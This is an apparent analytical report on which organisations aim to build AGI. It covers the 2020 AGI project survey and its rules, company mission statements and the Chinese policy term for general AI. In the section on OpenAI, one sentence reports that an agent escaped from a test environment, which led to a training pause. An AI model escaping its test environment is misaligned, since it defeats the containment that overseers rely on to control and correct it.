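For the 2020 survey, the researchers read three years of the AGI community's journal and conference papers. They also searched Google, Google Scholar, LinkedIn, Crunchbase (a database of companies) and GitHub (a site where programmers share code), and followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. Crunchbase and GitHub, both new sources, supplied 25 of the 39 projects that weren't in the 2017 survey.

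The 2020 survey used only public information and searched mainly in English, so it gave its count of 72 projects as a minimum. Six of those projects had already been running in 2017 without any public presence, and a similar number may have been invisible in 2020. The search began with an AGI journal and then used keywords, a method that mostly finds people who use the AGI community's vocabulary. What people called their work therefore influenced the results before the researchers assessed any particular project.

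Fitzgerald and colleagues put each candidate into one of five categories:

- Active AGI projects had worked towards building AGI at some point from 2018 to 2020.
- Inactive AGI projects had done so from 2015 to 2017 and then stopped, and the researchers had new information about them.
- "Other notable projects" were a mixture of older inactive projects, work on related hardware or safety, and some well-known narrow AI groups.
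- "Other projects" described themselves as working on AGI but showed little sign of it.
- The remaining candidates weren't worth including in the survey.

To count as active, a project needed only one public update in three years, such as a paper or a blog post, and the update didn't have to report any progress. Uber AI Labs counted as active in 2020 even though Uber had shut it down that year.

The researchers then read what each active project had published and recorded seven attributes of the project, a process social scientists call coding.

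| Attribute | What the researchers recorded | Result for the 72 projects in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Institution | The kind of organisation that runs the project | 39 in private companies, 15 in universities, 6 in public companies, 6 in nonprofits, 3 in government and 7 in none; four projects count twice |
| Open-source code | Whether outsiders can get the project's AGI code | 33 publish at least some, 5 share it on request and 34 do neither |
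| Military connections | Any military funding or collaboration, however small | 9 have a connection, 2 have none and 61 are unclear |
| Nationality | The country that the project's leaders work from | 32 in the United States and 5 in China |
| Stated goals | What the project says its AGI is for | 38 say benefiting humanity, 26 say advancing knowledge and 3 say profit; some give several goals |
| Engagement on safety | Whether the project works on AGI safety, acknowledges it or dismisses it | 18 work on it, 12 acknowledge it, 4 dismiss it and 38 are unclear |
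| Size | Mainly the number of full-time staff | 30 are small, with about 5 people or fewer, and 4 are large, with about 50 or more |

The row on goals shows that public statements can reveal little about a project's aims. For-profit companies ran 45 of the projects, but only three projects had a stated goal of making a profit. Fitzgerald and colleagues counted only explicit statements, so they recorded the company Graphen as humanitarian because it hoped to use AI to "make an impact in real life". They noticed that Graphen was also advertising "enterprise-ready" products, and warned that profit was probably a more common goal than their figures suggested.

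They also acknowledged how much depended on their own judgement. They borrowed Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set", meaning a group without a sharp boundary, and invited readers to check the evidence and reach other conclusions. Readers can do this because the appendices give a reason for nearly every exclusion.

### Why most deep learning was left out

A project could normally qualify as active if its people said they were working on AGI, or if they were trying to build something that would count as AGI, human-level intelligence or superintelligence. The first criterion is the declaration test, and the second is close to the design test. A project that used only deep learning and related techniques could qualify only if its people explicitly said they were trying to build AGI.

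Fitzgerald and colleagues gave two reasons for this rule. Too many groups were using deep learning for anyone to examine them one by one. Including them all would also have left the other projects far outnumbered, and the survey's main finding would have been the already well-known fact that many people were working on deep learning.

Both practical reasons explain why the researchers needed to shorten the list, but they don't show that a deep-learning group that never mentions AGI isn't trying to build it. Suppose two groups both want a machine that can reason about any subject, and neither uses the term "AGI". If one is writing logical rules and the other is training a neural network, only the first could qualify under the 2020 rules.

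The second reason is still a good one, because a list of every speech recogniser and photo sorter would not have helped a government that wanted to know who was building AGI. But the researchers could also have kept the list manageable by examining the few largest deep-learning groups, however those groups described themselves. They came close to this when they searched carefully for AGI projects at Alibaba, Amazon, Apple, Intel, Salesforce, Sony and Twitter and found none. Apart from Apple, which had a reputation for secrecy, these companies published a good deal about their research, so an outsider could have asked what their largest models were meant to do.

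Fitzgerald and colleagues recognized that the rule might leave out relevant work. They noted that experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI, and recommended further research on the question. If deep learning could lead to AGI, they said, the field would look substantially different from the one they had described. Their total of 72 is therefore a count of projects that met their rules, not an estimate of how much research was bringing AGI nearer.

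### The borderline decisions

Some exclusions followed from a sensible distinction between a researcher's hopes and an organisation's plans. Salesforce, which sells customer management software, had an AI project called Einstein. Its chief scientist, Richard Socher, reportedly wanted to build AGI, but the researchers found no AGI work at Einstein and left it out. Socher's ambition didn't make Einstein an AGI project if Salesforce was paying for better customer service.

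Covariant, which makes AI for robots, is a harder case. One of its founders told an interviewer that the company was trying to find out how to build "general AI for robotics". Fitzgerald and colleagues decided they didn't have enough information to call this AGI research. But they did include Olbrain, a small Indian company that was also trying to build general abilities for robots, such as grasping objects and planning movements. The most obvious difference between the two entries is that Olbrain called its work AGI.

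The survey also excluded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, because both worked on the safety of AGI rather than its development. CHAI expects that machines will eventually be more capable than humans and studies how to make such machines beneficial. The exclusions seem right, because someone can study how to make AGI safe while hoping that nobody builds it for a long time.

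They treated hardware the same way. Engineers at Tsinghua University in Beijing designed a chip called Tianjic with the stated goal of stimulating AGI development, but it didn't qualify because contributing to AGI, even intentionally, wasn't enough by itself.

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted a computer simulation of a whole brain as a type of AGI, so they included Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, two research programmes in Lausanne, Switzerland, that were trying to simulate brains. They excluded similarly ambitious brain research by the governments of the United States and Japan because it aimed to understand the brain rather than build one. A reader who doubts that a brain simulation would be AGI would remove Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, two of the four largest projects on the list.

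The decision about Tencent, a Chinese technology company, is hard to reconcile with the others. The survey lists Tencent's AI laboratory as an active project, although it notes that the laboratory's website didn't state any research interest in AGI. The main evidence was a Tencent program that beat leading players of the company's game *Honor of Kings* in 2019. Tencent reported that the program would eventually help it develop AGI, but a claim about where the work might lead is weak evidence of what the laboratory was trying to build.

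### Projects that had only the name

Another 39 entries had some connection to the term "AGI" but involved little AGI research. They included a program that plays checkers, a chatbot and software for handling dates and times. The makers of an assistant called Lisa said it was powered by AGI. Three companies on Crunchbase said they were using AGI, one to develop medical treatments and another to choose investments, but none had a working website.

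Fitzgerald and colleagues suspected that some of these projects used the term "AGI" to attract attention, for example by appearing in more search results. If so, the term was already useful for publicity in 2020, well before it could help a company raise billions of dollars. Several other entries were just collections of reading about AGI, whose authors had never said they were building anything.

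These cases show that the survey required more than a declaration. A deep-learning project had to say that it was trying to build AGI, and the researchers also looked for signs that its work matched. This check kept out companies like the imaginary start-up that talks to investors about AGI while checking building permits. It could not help the researchers find projects that do the relevant work without mentioning AGI.

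### The case of Google Brain

Google Brain was the most important project that the survey left out. The survey did include DeepMind, Google's other main AI research group. Fitzgerald and colleagues noted that Google Brain's researchers had worked with DeepMind on AGI, but they judged that Google Brain mainly did narrow AI and excluded it as "Not sufficiently focused on AGI".

Three years earlier, Google Brain had helped to produce the Transformer, the design on which modern general-purpose models are based. Eight researchers, most of them at Google Brain or elsewhere in Google's research division, introduced it in June 2017 in a paper called *Attention Is All You Need*. A Transformer is a neural network that compares all the words in a passage with one another at once. Earlier language networks usually processed one word at a time, which made them slow to train. Transformers can do much of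 this work in parallel, so developers could train far larger models on far more text.

OpenAI used the design for its GPT models, short for "generative pre-trained transformer". It published GPT-3 in May 2020, a month before Fitzgerald and colleagues began collecting most of their data. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write simple code, often after seeing only a few examples in the user's request.

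If better general-purpose models lead to AGI, Google Brain had made one of the largest contributions to it, yet the survey left it out. This is strong evidence that a list of declared AGI projects can miss very important research. The omission is also hard to defend because the survey included Tencent. Tencent had said that a game-playing program would help it towards AGI, while Google Brain had worked on AGI with a laboratory that was trying to build it.

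The Transformer doesn't show that Google Brain was aiming at AGI, though. Its inventors tested it mainly on translation from English into German and French, so they may only have wanted a better translation system. Fitzgerald and colleagues may therefore have been right about Google Brain's aim and still have left out the group whose work had the larger effect.

In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind. Researchers from Google Brain, which had been too narrow for the list, now belonged to an organisation that openly aimed to build AGI. Under a strict declaration test, their research would have become AGI research on the day of the merger, even though some of them presumably kept working on the same problems. The test gives the same odd result for Meta's announcement of its goal of general intelligence. However, the merger is poor evidence of what Google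 Brain was trying to do in 2020, because Google made the decision in 2023, after ChatGPT had changed its plans.

### What the declaration rule got right

OpenAI and DeepMind both relied on deep learning, which would not have qualified them for the survey on its own. The survey included them because both said they were trying to build AGI, and it ranked them among the four largest projects, along with Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. A government official using the survey to decide which organisations to watch would have been watching OpenAI two years before it released ChatGPT.

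The method relied on public statements, and it worked well here because the two companies had good reasons to be open about their goal. They were competing for researchers who wanted to work on AGI, and in 2019 OpenAI had received $1 billion from Microsoft explicitly to develop it. The method would work less well for companies with a reason to keep their goal quiet.

The ranking was less informative because it depended mostly on the number of staff, which Fitzgerald and colleagues warned was only a rough guide to a project's ability to build AGI. OpenAI and the Human Brain Project both counted as large, although one was training language models and the other was simulating brain tissue. The official would have known that OpenAI was one of four big projects, but not that its method was about to advance much faster than the others' methods.

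Google Brain's absence shows that a list based on the declaration rule can miss an important contributor, but one case doesn't show how often the rule fails. Finding out how many others were missing would require checking the deep-learning groups that the researchers excluded from the survey because there were too many to check.

### GovAI's "AGI labs"

The 2020 figures predate ChatGPT and are a poor guide to the number of AGI projects in 2026. The deep-learning rule would also be much harder to apply in a new census. In 2020 it removed a large group of projects and left a varied list of logic systems, brain simulations and cognitive architectures. The leading general-purpose models now all rely on deep learning, so whether their developers were included would depend almost entirely on what they said.

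The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, faced a smaller version of this problem in 2023. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what "AGI labs" should do to reduce risk. They had to specify which organisations they meant, even though they weren't trying to count projects. They defined an AGI lab as an organisation with the stated goal of building AGI, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

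They then added Microsoft and Meta, because those companies were doing similar research, such as training very large models. This departed from their own definition, which was based on stated goals, but it was sensible because the two companies' models raised many of the same concerns. Meta's later conduct supports the decision. Zuckerberg announced the goal of building general intelligence the following year, so Meta's research in 2023 was a better guide to its later aim than its statements had been. By the same standard, Google Brain would probably have counted as an AGI lab even without the merger.

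Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from AGI labs, universities, civil society and elsewhere to take a survey, and 51 replied. The experts rated 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% agreed with each statement. Support was highest for practices such as assessing a model's risks before release and letting outsiders audit it, and 98% agreed with each of these.

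The survey counted Microsoft and Meta as AGI labs, so any respondents who worked there were in that group. The stricter definition would have put them under "other tech company". Respondents from AGI labs gave an average rating of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academics. This comparison is therefore partly between people at companies that train very large models and people who work elsewhere, whether or not their employers had said they wanted AGI.

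Schuett and colleagues also pointed out that most of the 50 practices aren't specific to AGI labs. They thought the findings might be relevant to any organisation that develops increasingly general-purpose systems, even if it doesn't aim to build AGI.

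## What do the developers of general-purpose models say they are building?

Most large developers of general-purpose models now name either AGI or superintelligence as a goal. But a company may use one term on its website, another in its tax return and a third with investors, so the declaration test can give different results for the same company in the same year.

### OpenAI's changing mission

OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission on its yearly tax return, and the American tax authority can use the answer to judge whether it still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, traced the wording from 2016 to 2024:

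- In 2016, the goal was to advance "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity.
- In 2021, it became to build "general-purpose artificial intelligence" that benefits humanity.
- In 2022, OpenAI added the word "safely".
- In 2024, it cut the statement down to ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

OpenAI's 2018 Charter made AGI the company's mission and promised to "attempt to directly build" it. Its tax returns, however, described the goal as general-purpose AI and did not name AGI until 2024. OpenAI trained GPT-4 while its official documents still described its goal in these two ways.

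OpenAI's mission after it restructured as a for-profit company is the one in its 2018 Charter, without the definition of AGI. Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission when it restructured, and the word "safely" did disappear from the mission in its tax returns. But because the remaining wording dates from 2018, the deletion is poor evidence of a new aim.

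In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles, and Euronews (2026) concluded that the company was giving AGI less emphasis. The word counts support this conclusion, since the Charter mentions AGI twelve times and the longer 2026 document only twice. But Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept the mission and added the goal of making "truly general AI" available to as many people as possible. OpenAI's *About* page also still includes the sentence "We are building safe and beneficial AGI". The company may mention AGI less often because it has lost interest in the goal or because the goal is already well known.

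A possibly more important change came in June 2026, when *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) listed three goals: an automated AI researcher, a faster-growing economy and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth. Altman and Pachocki also wrote that they don't want to automate everything and that people should keep deciding what is worth doing. A personal AGI that sorted out its owner's medical bills and then waited for instructions might not be autonomous enough to meet the Charter's definition.

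The automated researcher is closer to the Charter's aim. Altman and Pachocki think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. They want the researcher partly to help with the transition to a "post-AGI world". Deskhand, the imaginary company that wants only to sell office assistants, might like cheaper research, but it wouldn't want the researcher for that transition.

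By the end of the year, OpenAI's leaders were writing mainly about superintelligence. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but proposed that laboratories agree on limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

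That puts a condition on the goal but doesn't abandon it. OpenAI proposed stopping points that it could later pass, not a binding rule to stop short of the goal. Constantin points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first stopping point should be. OpenAI also says it paused training of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. The pause is evidence that OpenAI will accept some delay for safety, which is compatible with wanting AGI.

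### Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and Amazon

Google DeepMind has aimed to build AGI since before OpenAI existed, but its own page states this aim indirectly. The page describes AGI as something that AI will "ultimately" become and says staff are building "the next generation of AI systems". It is more direct about the past, saying that DeepMind set out in 2010 to build general AI systems. In *Who's Involved?*, Anthony Aguirre supports the claim that the company aims at AGI by citing its head, Demis Hassabis, who said that Google agreed to let DeepMind pursue general AI when it bought the company.

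Google DeepMind has also used different standards for AGI. *Pathways to AGI* quotes a 2025 definition that requires AI to be at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute notes that the company's safety team wrote that same year about AGI at roughly the 99th percentile of skilled adults. A system as good as the median accountant, programmer and translator could meet the first standard but fall far short of the second.

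DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download, is more direct. It called AGI "our ultimate goal" in the release note for its V4 models in April 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). Three months later, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that DeepSeek does only AGI and that everything else is a by-product, according to a Hangzhou newspaper report, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻* (林, 2026). He reportedly compared fighting over customers now to grabbing sesame seeds, and said the watermelons would come later.

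Liang's account of the business fits this. He said that many of DeepSeek's products were unfinished, that the company had chosen not to fix them, and that it didn't want to build a dominant app or compete for business customers. One would expect the same choices from Harrow, Deskhand's imaginary rival, which wants AGI for its own sake. Liang also put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into a funding round of more than 50 billion (roughly $7 billion) in June. He was talking to investors while raising more, so he had a reason to sound ambitious. But telling investors that revenue can wait could put them off, which makes it less likely that he said it only to impress them.

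Amazon is almost the reverse, because it has put AGI in the name of a group that mostly makes products. Fortune (2025) reported that the group began after ChatGPT's launch, when Amazon was scrambling for a competitive language model that could revive Alexa. In a December 2025 memo published by Amazon, chief executive Andy Jassy referred to "the team we've called 'AGI'", which sounds as if AGI is more the team's name than its goal. He praised the team's Nova models for their price and performance and for the tens of thousands of companies using them.

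The same memo put Pieter Abbeel in charge of the group's research on frontier models. Abbeel co-founded Covariant, a robotics company that was a borderline case in the 2020 survey by Fitzgerald and colleagues. His new title would not have been enough to decide whether Covariant was aiming at AGI.

Amazon also opened a smaller AGI laboratory in San Francisco in late 2024 for long-term research. Even there, it promised "practical AI that can actually do things for us", and Amazon Science later described the goal of the laboratory's field as "useful general intelligence". The laboratory's first head, David Luan, left in February 2026, and it closed in July, according to AI Engineer's *Agents, codebases, and teams*. Amazon told Millward (2026, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*) that it was cutting jobs in the AGI organisation to focus on what mattered most for customers.

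When Amazon chose what to keep, it used its customers' needs as the standard, as Deskhand would, and didn't mention AGI as a reason to keep anything. However, a company that wanted AGI for its own sake could also close a laboratory that was doing badly, and PCWPlus' *Bezárta alig másfél éves AGI-laborját az Amazon* reports that Amazon is still building large models.

### The companies that say "superintelligence"

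A company that sets out to build superintelligence would normally reach AGI first. Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI, is the simplest case. Aguirre quotes its founding announcement, in which the company promised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It planned to sell nothing before then, so it has no other product, such as an office assistant, that could make its aim unclear.

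In the early 2025 statement that Aguirre quotes, Alibaba said it was confident that better foundation models and more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) would bring it "closer to achieving AGI". That September, chief executive Eddie Wu told Alibaba's cloud conference that AGI was only a starting point and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba also sells the computing power on which other companies would run such systems, so it would profit even if another company built them.

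Meta and Microsoft both stress the adjective they put before "superintelligence". Zuckerberg's stated goal was "general intelligence" in January 2024 and "personal superintelligence" by July 2025. He said Meta would help each person pursue their own goals, whereas rivals wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. These aims differ in who would control the system and what they would use it for, but an assistant that knew more than any expert and could act for its owner in any part of life would still be very general. Shortly before the July statement, Meta paid more than $14 billion for a share of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new superintelligence laboratory.

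Microsoft may be building something less general than AGI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a team for "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He described systems that work on particular problems within limits, and rejected an unbounded system with a high degree of autonomy. One of his examples was medical superintelligence, which would diagnose illnesses better than any doctor. A system that did only that would be superhuman but narrow, like AlphaFold. *Pathways to AGI* interprets Microsoft's position as treating AGI as a stage on the way to something else, but a company could build Suleyman's medical system without first building AGI.

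### Anthropic and "powerful AI"

Anthropic's leaders avoid the term AGI but describe something very like it. Windows Central reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called AGI a "marketing term" at about the time he was predicting AI that could surpass almost all humans at almost everything. He prefers "powerful AI", and in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* he gave the phrase a fairly exact meaning. Powerful AI would:

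- be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields
- use a computer in all the ways a person working remotely can
- carry out tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself
- run as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast as a person.

Amodei's shorter description was "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Such a system would easily meet OpenAI's shorter definition of AGI, "generally smarter than humans". It would probably meet the Charter's definition too, though that depends on how well it could do physical work by controlling robots. Morris and colleagues would place it near the top of their levels.

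It is less certain whether Amodei's "country of geniuses" would meet two other definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks for long-term memory, which Amodei doesn't mention, although a system without it would struggle with the weeks-long tasks he describes. Chollet's definition concerns how little practice a system needs to learn new skills, and Amodei's systems could have acquired their abilities by training on the whole internet.

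Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann prefers a third term, "transformative AI". *Pathways to AGI* describes his test for it. An AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. AI becomes transformative when it can pass for 50% of jobs, weighted by pay. Suppose an economy has one lawyer who earns $400,000 and nine cleaners who earn $30,000 each. An AI that passed only as the lawyer would cover one job in ten but about 60% of the pay, so it would qualify. Mann's test is close to the Charter's definition of AGI, but it specifies that "most" work means the work that earns most of the pay.

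None of this proves that Anthropic is trying to build such a system. Amodei's statements are mostly forecasts, and a person can forecast something without wanting it. Fortune (2026), for example, reported that in a January 2026 essay he expected AI as capable as all humans within two years. Anthropic's stated mission is to help the world pass safely through the arrival of transformative AI, and it could in principle fulfil that mission if another company built the AI. In that case Anthropic would resemble Deskhand, which foresees AGI but isn't seeking it.

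The comparison fails because of the reason Anthropic gives for training models. Since 2023 it has argued that much safety research requires access to the most capable models, so a safety-minded laboratory has to build them. Capable models are therefore a means to its end, not just a foreseen side effect. If Anthropic keeps building at the frontier until powerful AI exists, it will have built powerful AI on purpose. The Future of Life Institute's late-2025 index recorded a commitment by Anthropic to pause if its models outpaced its safeguards, but this commitment is a condition on the goal, like OpenAI's proposed limits.

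Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, has a different complaint about the word. She suggested in January 2026 that the idea itself was outdated, telling CNBC that by some definitions "we've already surpassed" AGI, according to Tech Newsday's *The AGI concept is already outdated, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026). Her main example was that Claude could write code about as well as many professional engineers, including some at Anthropic. But she also said that Claude "still can't do a lot of things that humans can do", as Briefly's *Anthropic's president says the idea of AGI may already be outdated* reports. Her statements are consistent with her brother's, because she was comparing Claude with people at one kind of work and he was predicting a system that equals them at everything.

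A company that changes its wording changes its aim only if it also changes what it would count as success. Anthropic's move from "AGI" to "powerful AI" makes little difference by that standard, but Microsoft's adjective could make a large one. OpenAI may have changed its aim somewhat while keeping the term "AGI", if by "personal AGI" it now means a helpful assistant rather than a system that does most of the world's work.

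### The companies that reject or doubt the goal

Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French company Mistral, told the New York Times in 2024 that the rhetoric of AGI was "about creating God", and that as an atheist he didn't believe in AGI. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told the same newspaper in 2025 that existing technology was not sufficient to reach AGI. Late that year, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, put the chance of reaching it with current methods at between zero and 1%.

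Cohere and IBM both mainly sell AI to businesses for jobs such as searching company documents, and neither has announced a plan to build anything that meets a definition of AGI. This is better evidence of the companies' aims than Frosst's and Krishna's forecasts, because LeCun makes similar forecasts, yet he is trying to build human-level AI.

Mistral is harder to classify. It trains broad models that write, translate and code, and it tries to keep up with the best American ones. If those models reached human level at most tasks in 2028 and Mistral matched them in 2029, it would have built AGI, which Mensch doesn't believe in. But trying to match competitors' products is different from trying to reach AGI, because Mistral could stop whenever its competitors did.

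In the table below, the contribution test assumes that better general-purpose models lead to AGI. If they don't, most of the contributions are small.

| Developer | Words used | What it is building | Declaration test | Design test | Contribution test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Safe and beneficial AGI" (current page); superintelligence within limits (November 2026) | Frontier models, agents and an automated AI researcher | Yes | Yes | Large |
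| Google DeepMind | "Ultimately" AGI (current page) | Frontier models, simulated worlds and scientific AI | Yes, counting Hassabis's statements | Yes | Large |
| DeepSeek | "Our ultimate goal of AGI" (April 2026) | Downloadable general-purpose models | Yes | Yes | Large |
| Amazon's AGI group | "AGI" as a team name (December 2025) | Nova models and agents for customers | In name only | Probably not | Moderate |
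| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" (July 2025) | Frontier models and assistants | Yes | Probably | Moderate |
| Microsoft | "Humanist superintelligence" (November 2025) | Assistants and specialised expert systems | Not for AGI | Unclear | Moderate |
| Safe Superintelligence | "A safe superintelligence" (2024) | Only that | Yes | Yes | Unknown, because it publishes little |
| Alibaba | AGI, then superintelligence (2025) | Qwen models and cloud computing | Yes | Probably | Large |
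| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" (since 2024) | Claude models and agents | No | Very probably | Large |
| Mistral | AGI as "creating God" (2024) | General-purpose models | No | Unclear | Moderate |
| Cohere | Current methods can't reach AGI (2025) | Language models for businesses | No | Probably not | Small |
| IBM | Current methods almost certainly can't reach AGI (2025) | AI for businesses | No | Probably not | Small |

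The declaration and design tests differ most clearly on Amazon and Anthropic. A list of companies with "AGI" in their job advertisements would include Amazon and leave out Anthropic, although Anthropic is much more likely to be trying to build AGI.

### How outside lists handle the wording

Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, lists nine companies as intending to develop AGI or superintelligence: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence. He says he included only companies that had explicitly stated this intention, either in public or in reply to a 2024 survey by the institute. The list is on the website of *Keep the Future Human*, his essay against building AGI.

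Anthropic's entry doesn't satisfy this rule. Aguirre writes that Amodei dislikes the term "AGI" and "did not explicitly say that he wants to build it", but applies the design test and includes the company because many people would regard powerful AI as equivalent to AGI. Schuett and colleagues made the same kind of exception to their own rule for Microsoft and Meta.

Some of Aguirre's other evidence is weaker than the rule suggests. For Zhipu, he cites a report that it was developing video generation as a pathway to AGI, and the Alibaba quotation is about getting closer to AGI. Elon Musk's statement for xAI fits the rule, since he said the company's overarching goal was to build "a good AGI". The list leaves out Amazon, despite its team's name. It also leaves out Microsoft, but the models Aguirre mentions date from early 2025, before Suleyman announced his superintelligence team.

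The Future of Life Institute avoids most of these decisions in its index of company safety practices. It asks eight developers, including Anthropic and Meta, how they would keep AGI under control, regardless of what each company calls its goal.

### Why a company might claim the aim

The best evidence that the word helps with recruitment comes from Zuckerberg. When he announced Meta's goal of general intelligence in 2024, he told The Verge that conveying it was important because many of the best researchers want to work on more ambitious problems. Amazon also uses the word on its recruiting page, where it invites applicants to join "Amazon Artificial General Intelligence" and then describes work on frontier models and agents. Neither case shows how many researchers the word attracted.

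There is good evidence that investors will fund companies that aim at AGI. 林 reports that one Chinese fund put all 2.9 billion yuan of its capital into DeepSeek, a company whose founder says products are a by-product. The fund might have invested in a good model-maker whatever its aim. Bloomberg Law's *Why All the Buzz About AGI?* (2025) describes AGI as a "rallying cry" that guides research plans and marketing as companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars. That spending is weak evidence of any one company's aim, because the same data centre can be used both to train a more general model and to serve customers.

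A grand mission can also justify decisions that would look strange in an ordinary business. Altman admits in his principles that OpenAI does things that "look weird", such as buying huge amounts of computing power while its revenue is relatively small, which he explains by a belief in universal prosperity. The Decoder noticed that the principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business moves. However, OpenAI adopted its mission in 2018, years before it had a large business to defend, which counts against the suspicion that the mission was written to fit the spending.

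### Why a company might disclaim it

Regulation gives companies a reason to avoid the word "superintelligence". In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that the Trump administration was setting up its first system for policing developers of "superintelligence". If such a system covered only companies that used the term, a company could avoid oversight by removing the term from its website.

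By contrast, OpenAI (2026) began the June policy agenda it wrote for governments with its AGI mission, and its leaders published their proposal on superintelligence about a month after The Information's report. A company that governments take seriously may have more influence over the rules, and that influence could matter more to it than escaping them. Companies do have an incentive to hide from regulators, but OpenAI's conduct is evidence that this incentive doesn't generally explain what they say.

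Concern for credibility is a better-supported explanation for avoiding the term "AGI", because several leaders give it as their reason. Dario Amodei wrote in 2024 that the term was imprecise and had gathered too much science fiction and hype. Altman made a similar complaint days before OpenAI announced its "AGI era". These explanations may be incomplete, since people rarely admit to avoiding a word for commercial reasons, but the term is imprecise whatever the leaders' motives.

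Public opinion gives companies another motive. In a poll of 2,000 American adults that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, and the wording of such questions can affect the answers. Suleyman's "humanist" and Zuckerberg's "personal" both seem designed to reassure people with such concerns. But both men kept the word "superintelligence", which probably alarms most people more than "AGI" does.

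## Is China's government aiming at AGI or at general-purpose AI?

Chinese officials use the phrase 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), which can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. *Rengong zhineng* is "artificial intelligence", and *tongyong* is "general" or "general-purpose". If a city promises to subsidise *tongyong rengong zhineng*, one translator can report that it is trying to match human intelligence, while another can report that it is helping local software companies. China's government has declared an interest in *tongyong rengong zhineng*, but the declaration test is hard to apply because the phrase is ambiguous.

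William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, two of the leading analysts of the Chinese phrase, have leaned toward different readings of it at different times. In *China's Advanced AI Research*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined hundreds of Chinese documents for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and concluded that the phrase refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, which might fall short of human intelligence, match it or exceed it. They preferred the translation "general AI" because it doesn't necessarily imply human-level machines. But in a later interview with Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat, Hannas and Chang said that Chinese writers use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese, and that "both sides are talking the same endgame."

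They also told Kuo that the Chinese phrase came from the AGI researcher Pei Wang, and that he used it to mean what Goertzel meant by AGI. This shows that "AGI" is a legitimate translation, but it doesn't show what a ministry meant by the phrase two decades later.

### The policy texts from 2017 to 2026

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, with the goal of making the country the world's leading AI power by 2030. One item in the plan covers "data-driven" mathematical models and theories of general AI, and the phrase "general AI" appears nowhere else in it. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* (2023) treats the plan as the announcement of China's intent to create AGI. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, an essay in his newsletter High Capacity, calls the reference a passing mention, which is more accurate because general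 AI is one research topic in a long plan. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (2025) adds that the plan also called for AI with strong powers of generalisation. However, a system can generalise well without being AGI, as when a program trained to recognise road signs on clear days also recognises them in fog.

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out, the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, build an "innovation ecosystem" and guard against risks. Fynn Heide, writing for GovAI in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, reported that this was the first time the summary of a Politburo meeting had promoted the technology. Heide saw a clear shift towards the kind of AI that OpenAI and DeepMind were developing.

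The party's newspaper, People's Daily, then explained the phrase. Chan emphasises that the article contrasted general AI with specialised AI, which does only specific tasks. By that standard, GPT-4 was already general AI. But the passage Chan quotes also called general AI "strong AI" and described it as drawing inferences as people do and solving new problems creatively, which is closer to AGI. The article does not decisively support either translation because it describes breadth and learning but does not specify how well the system must perform.

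The Beijing city government published measures to promote general AI a few weeks after the Politburo meeting. As Heide describes them, officials would pool computing power from Alibaba's cloud business and a local supercomputing centre, and give developers of large models priority access to it. They would also set up a data partnership with nine initial members and support research on reasoning. Chan finds these measures hardly different from ordinary support for AI. That is true of the computing and data measures, but the city also promised to explore "new paths" to *tongyong rengong zhineng* through robots and brain-inspired systems, which is some evidence that it wanted more than better chatbots.

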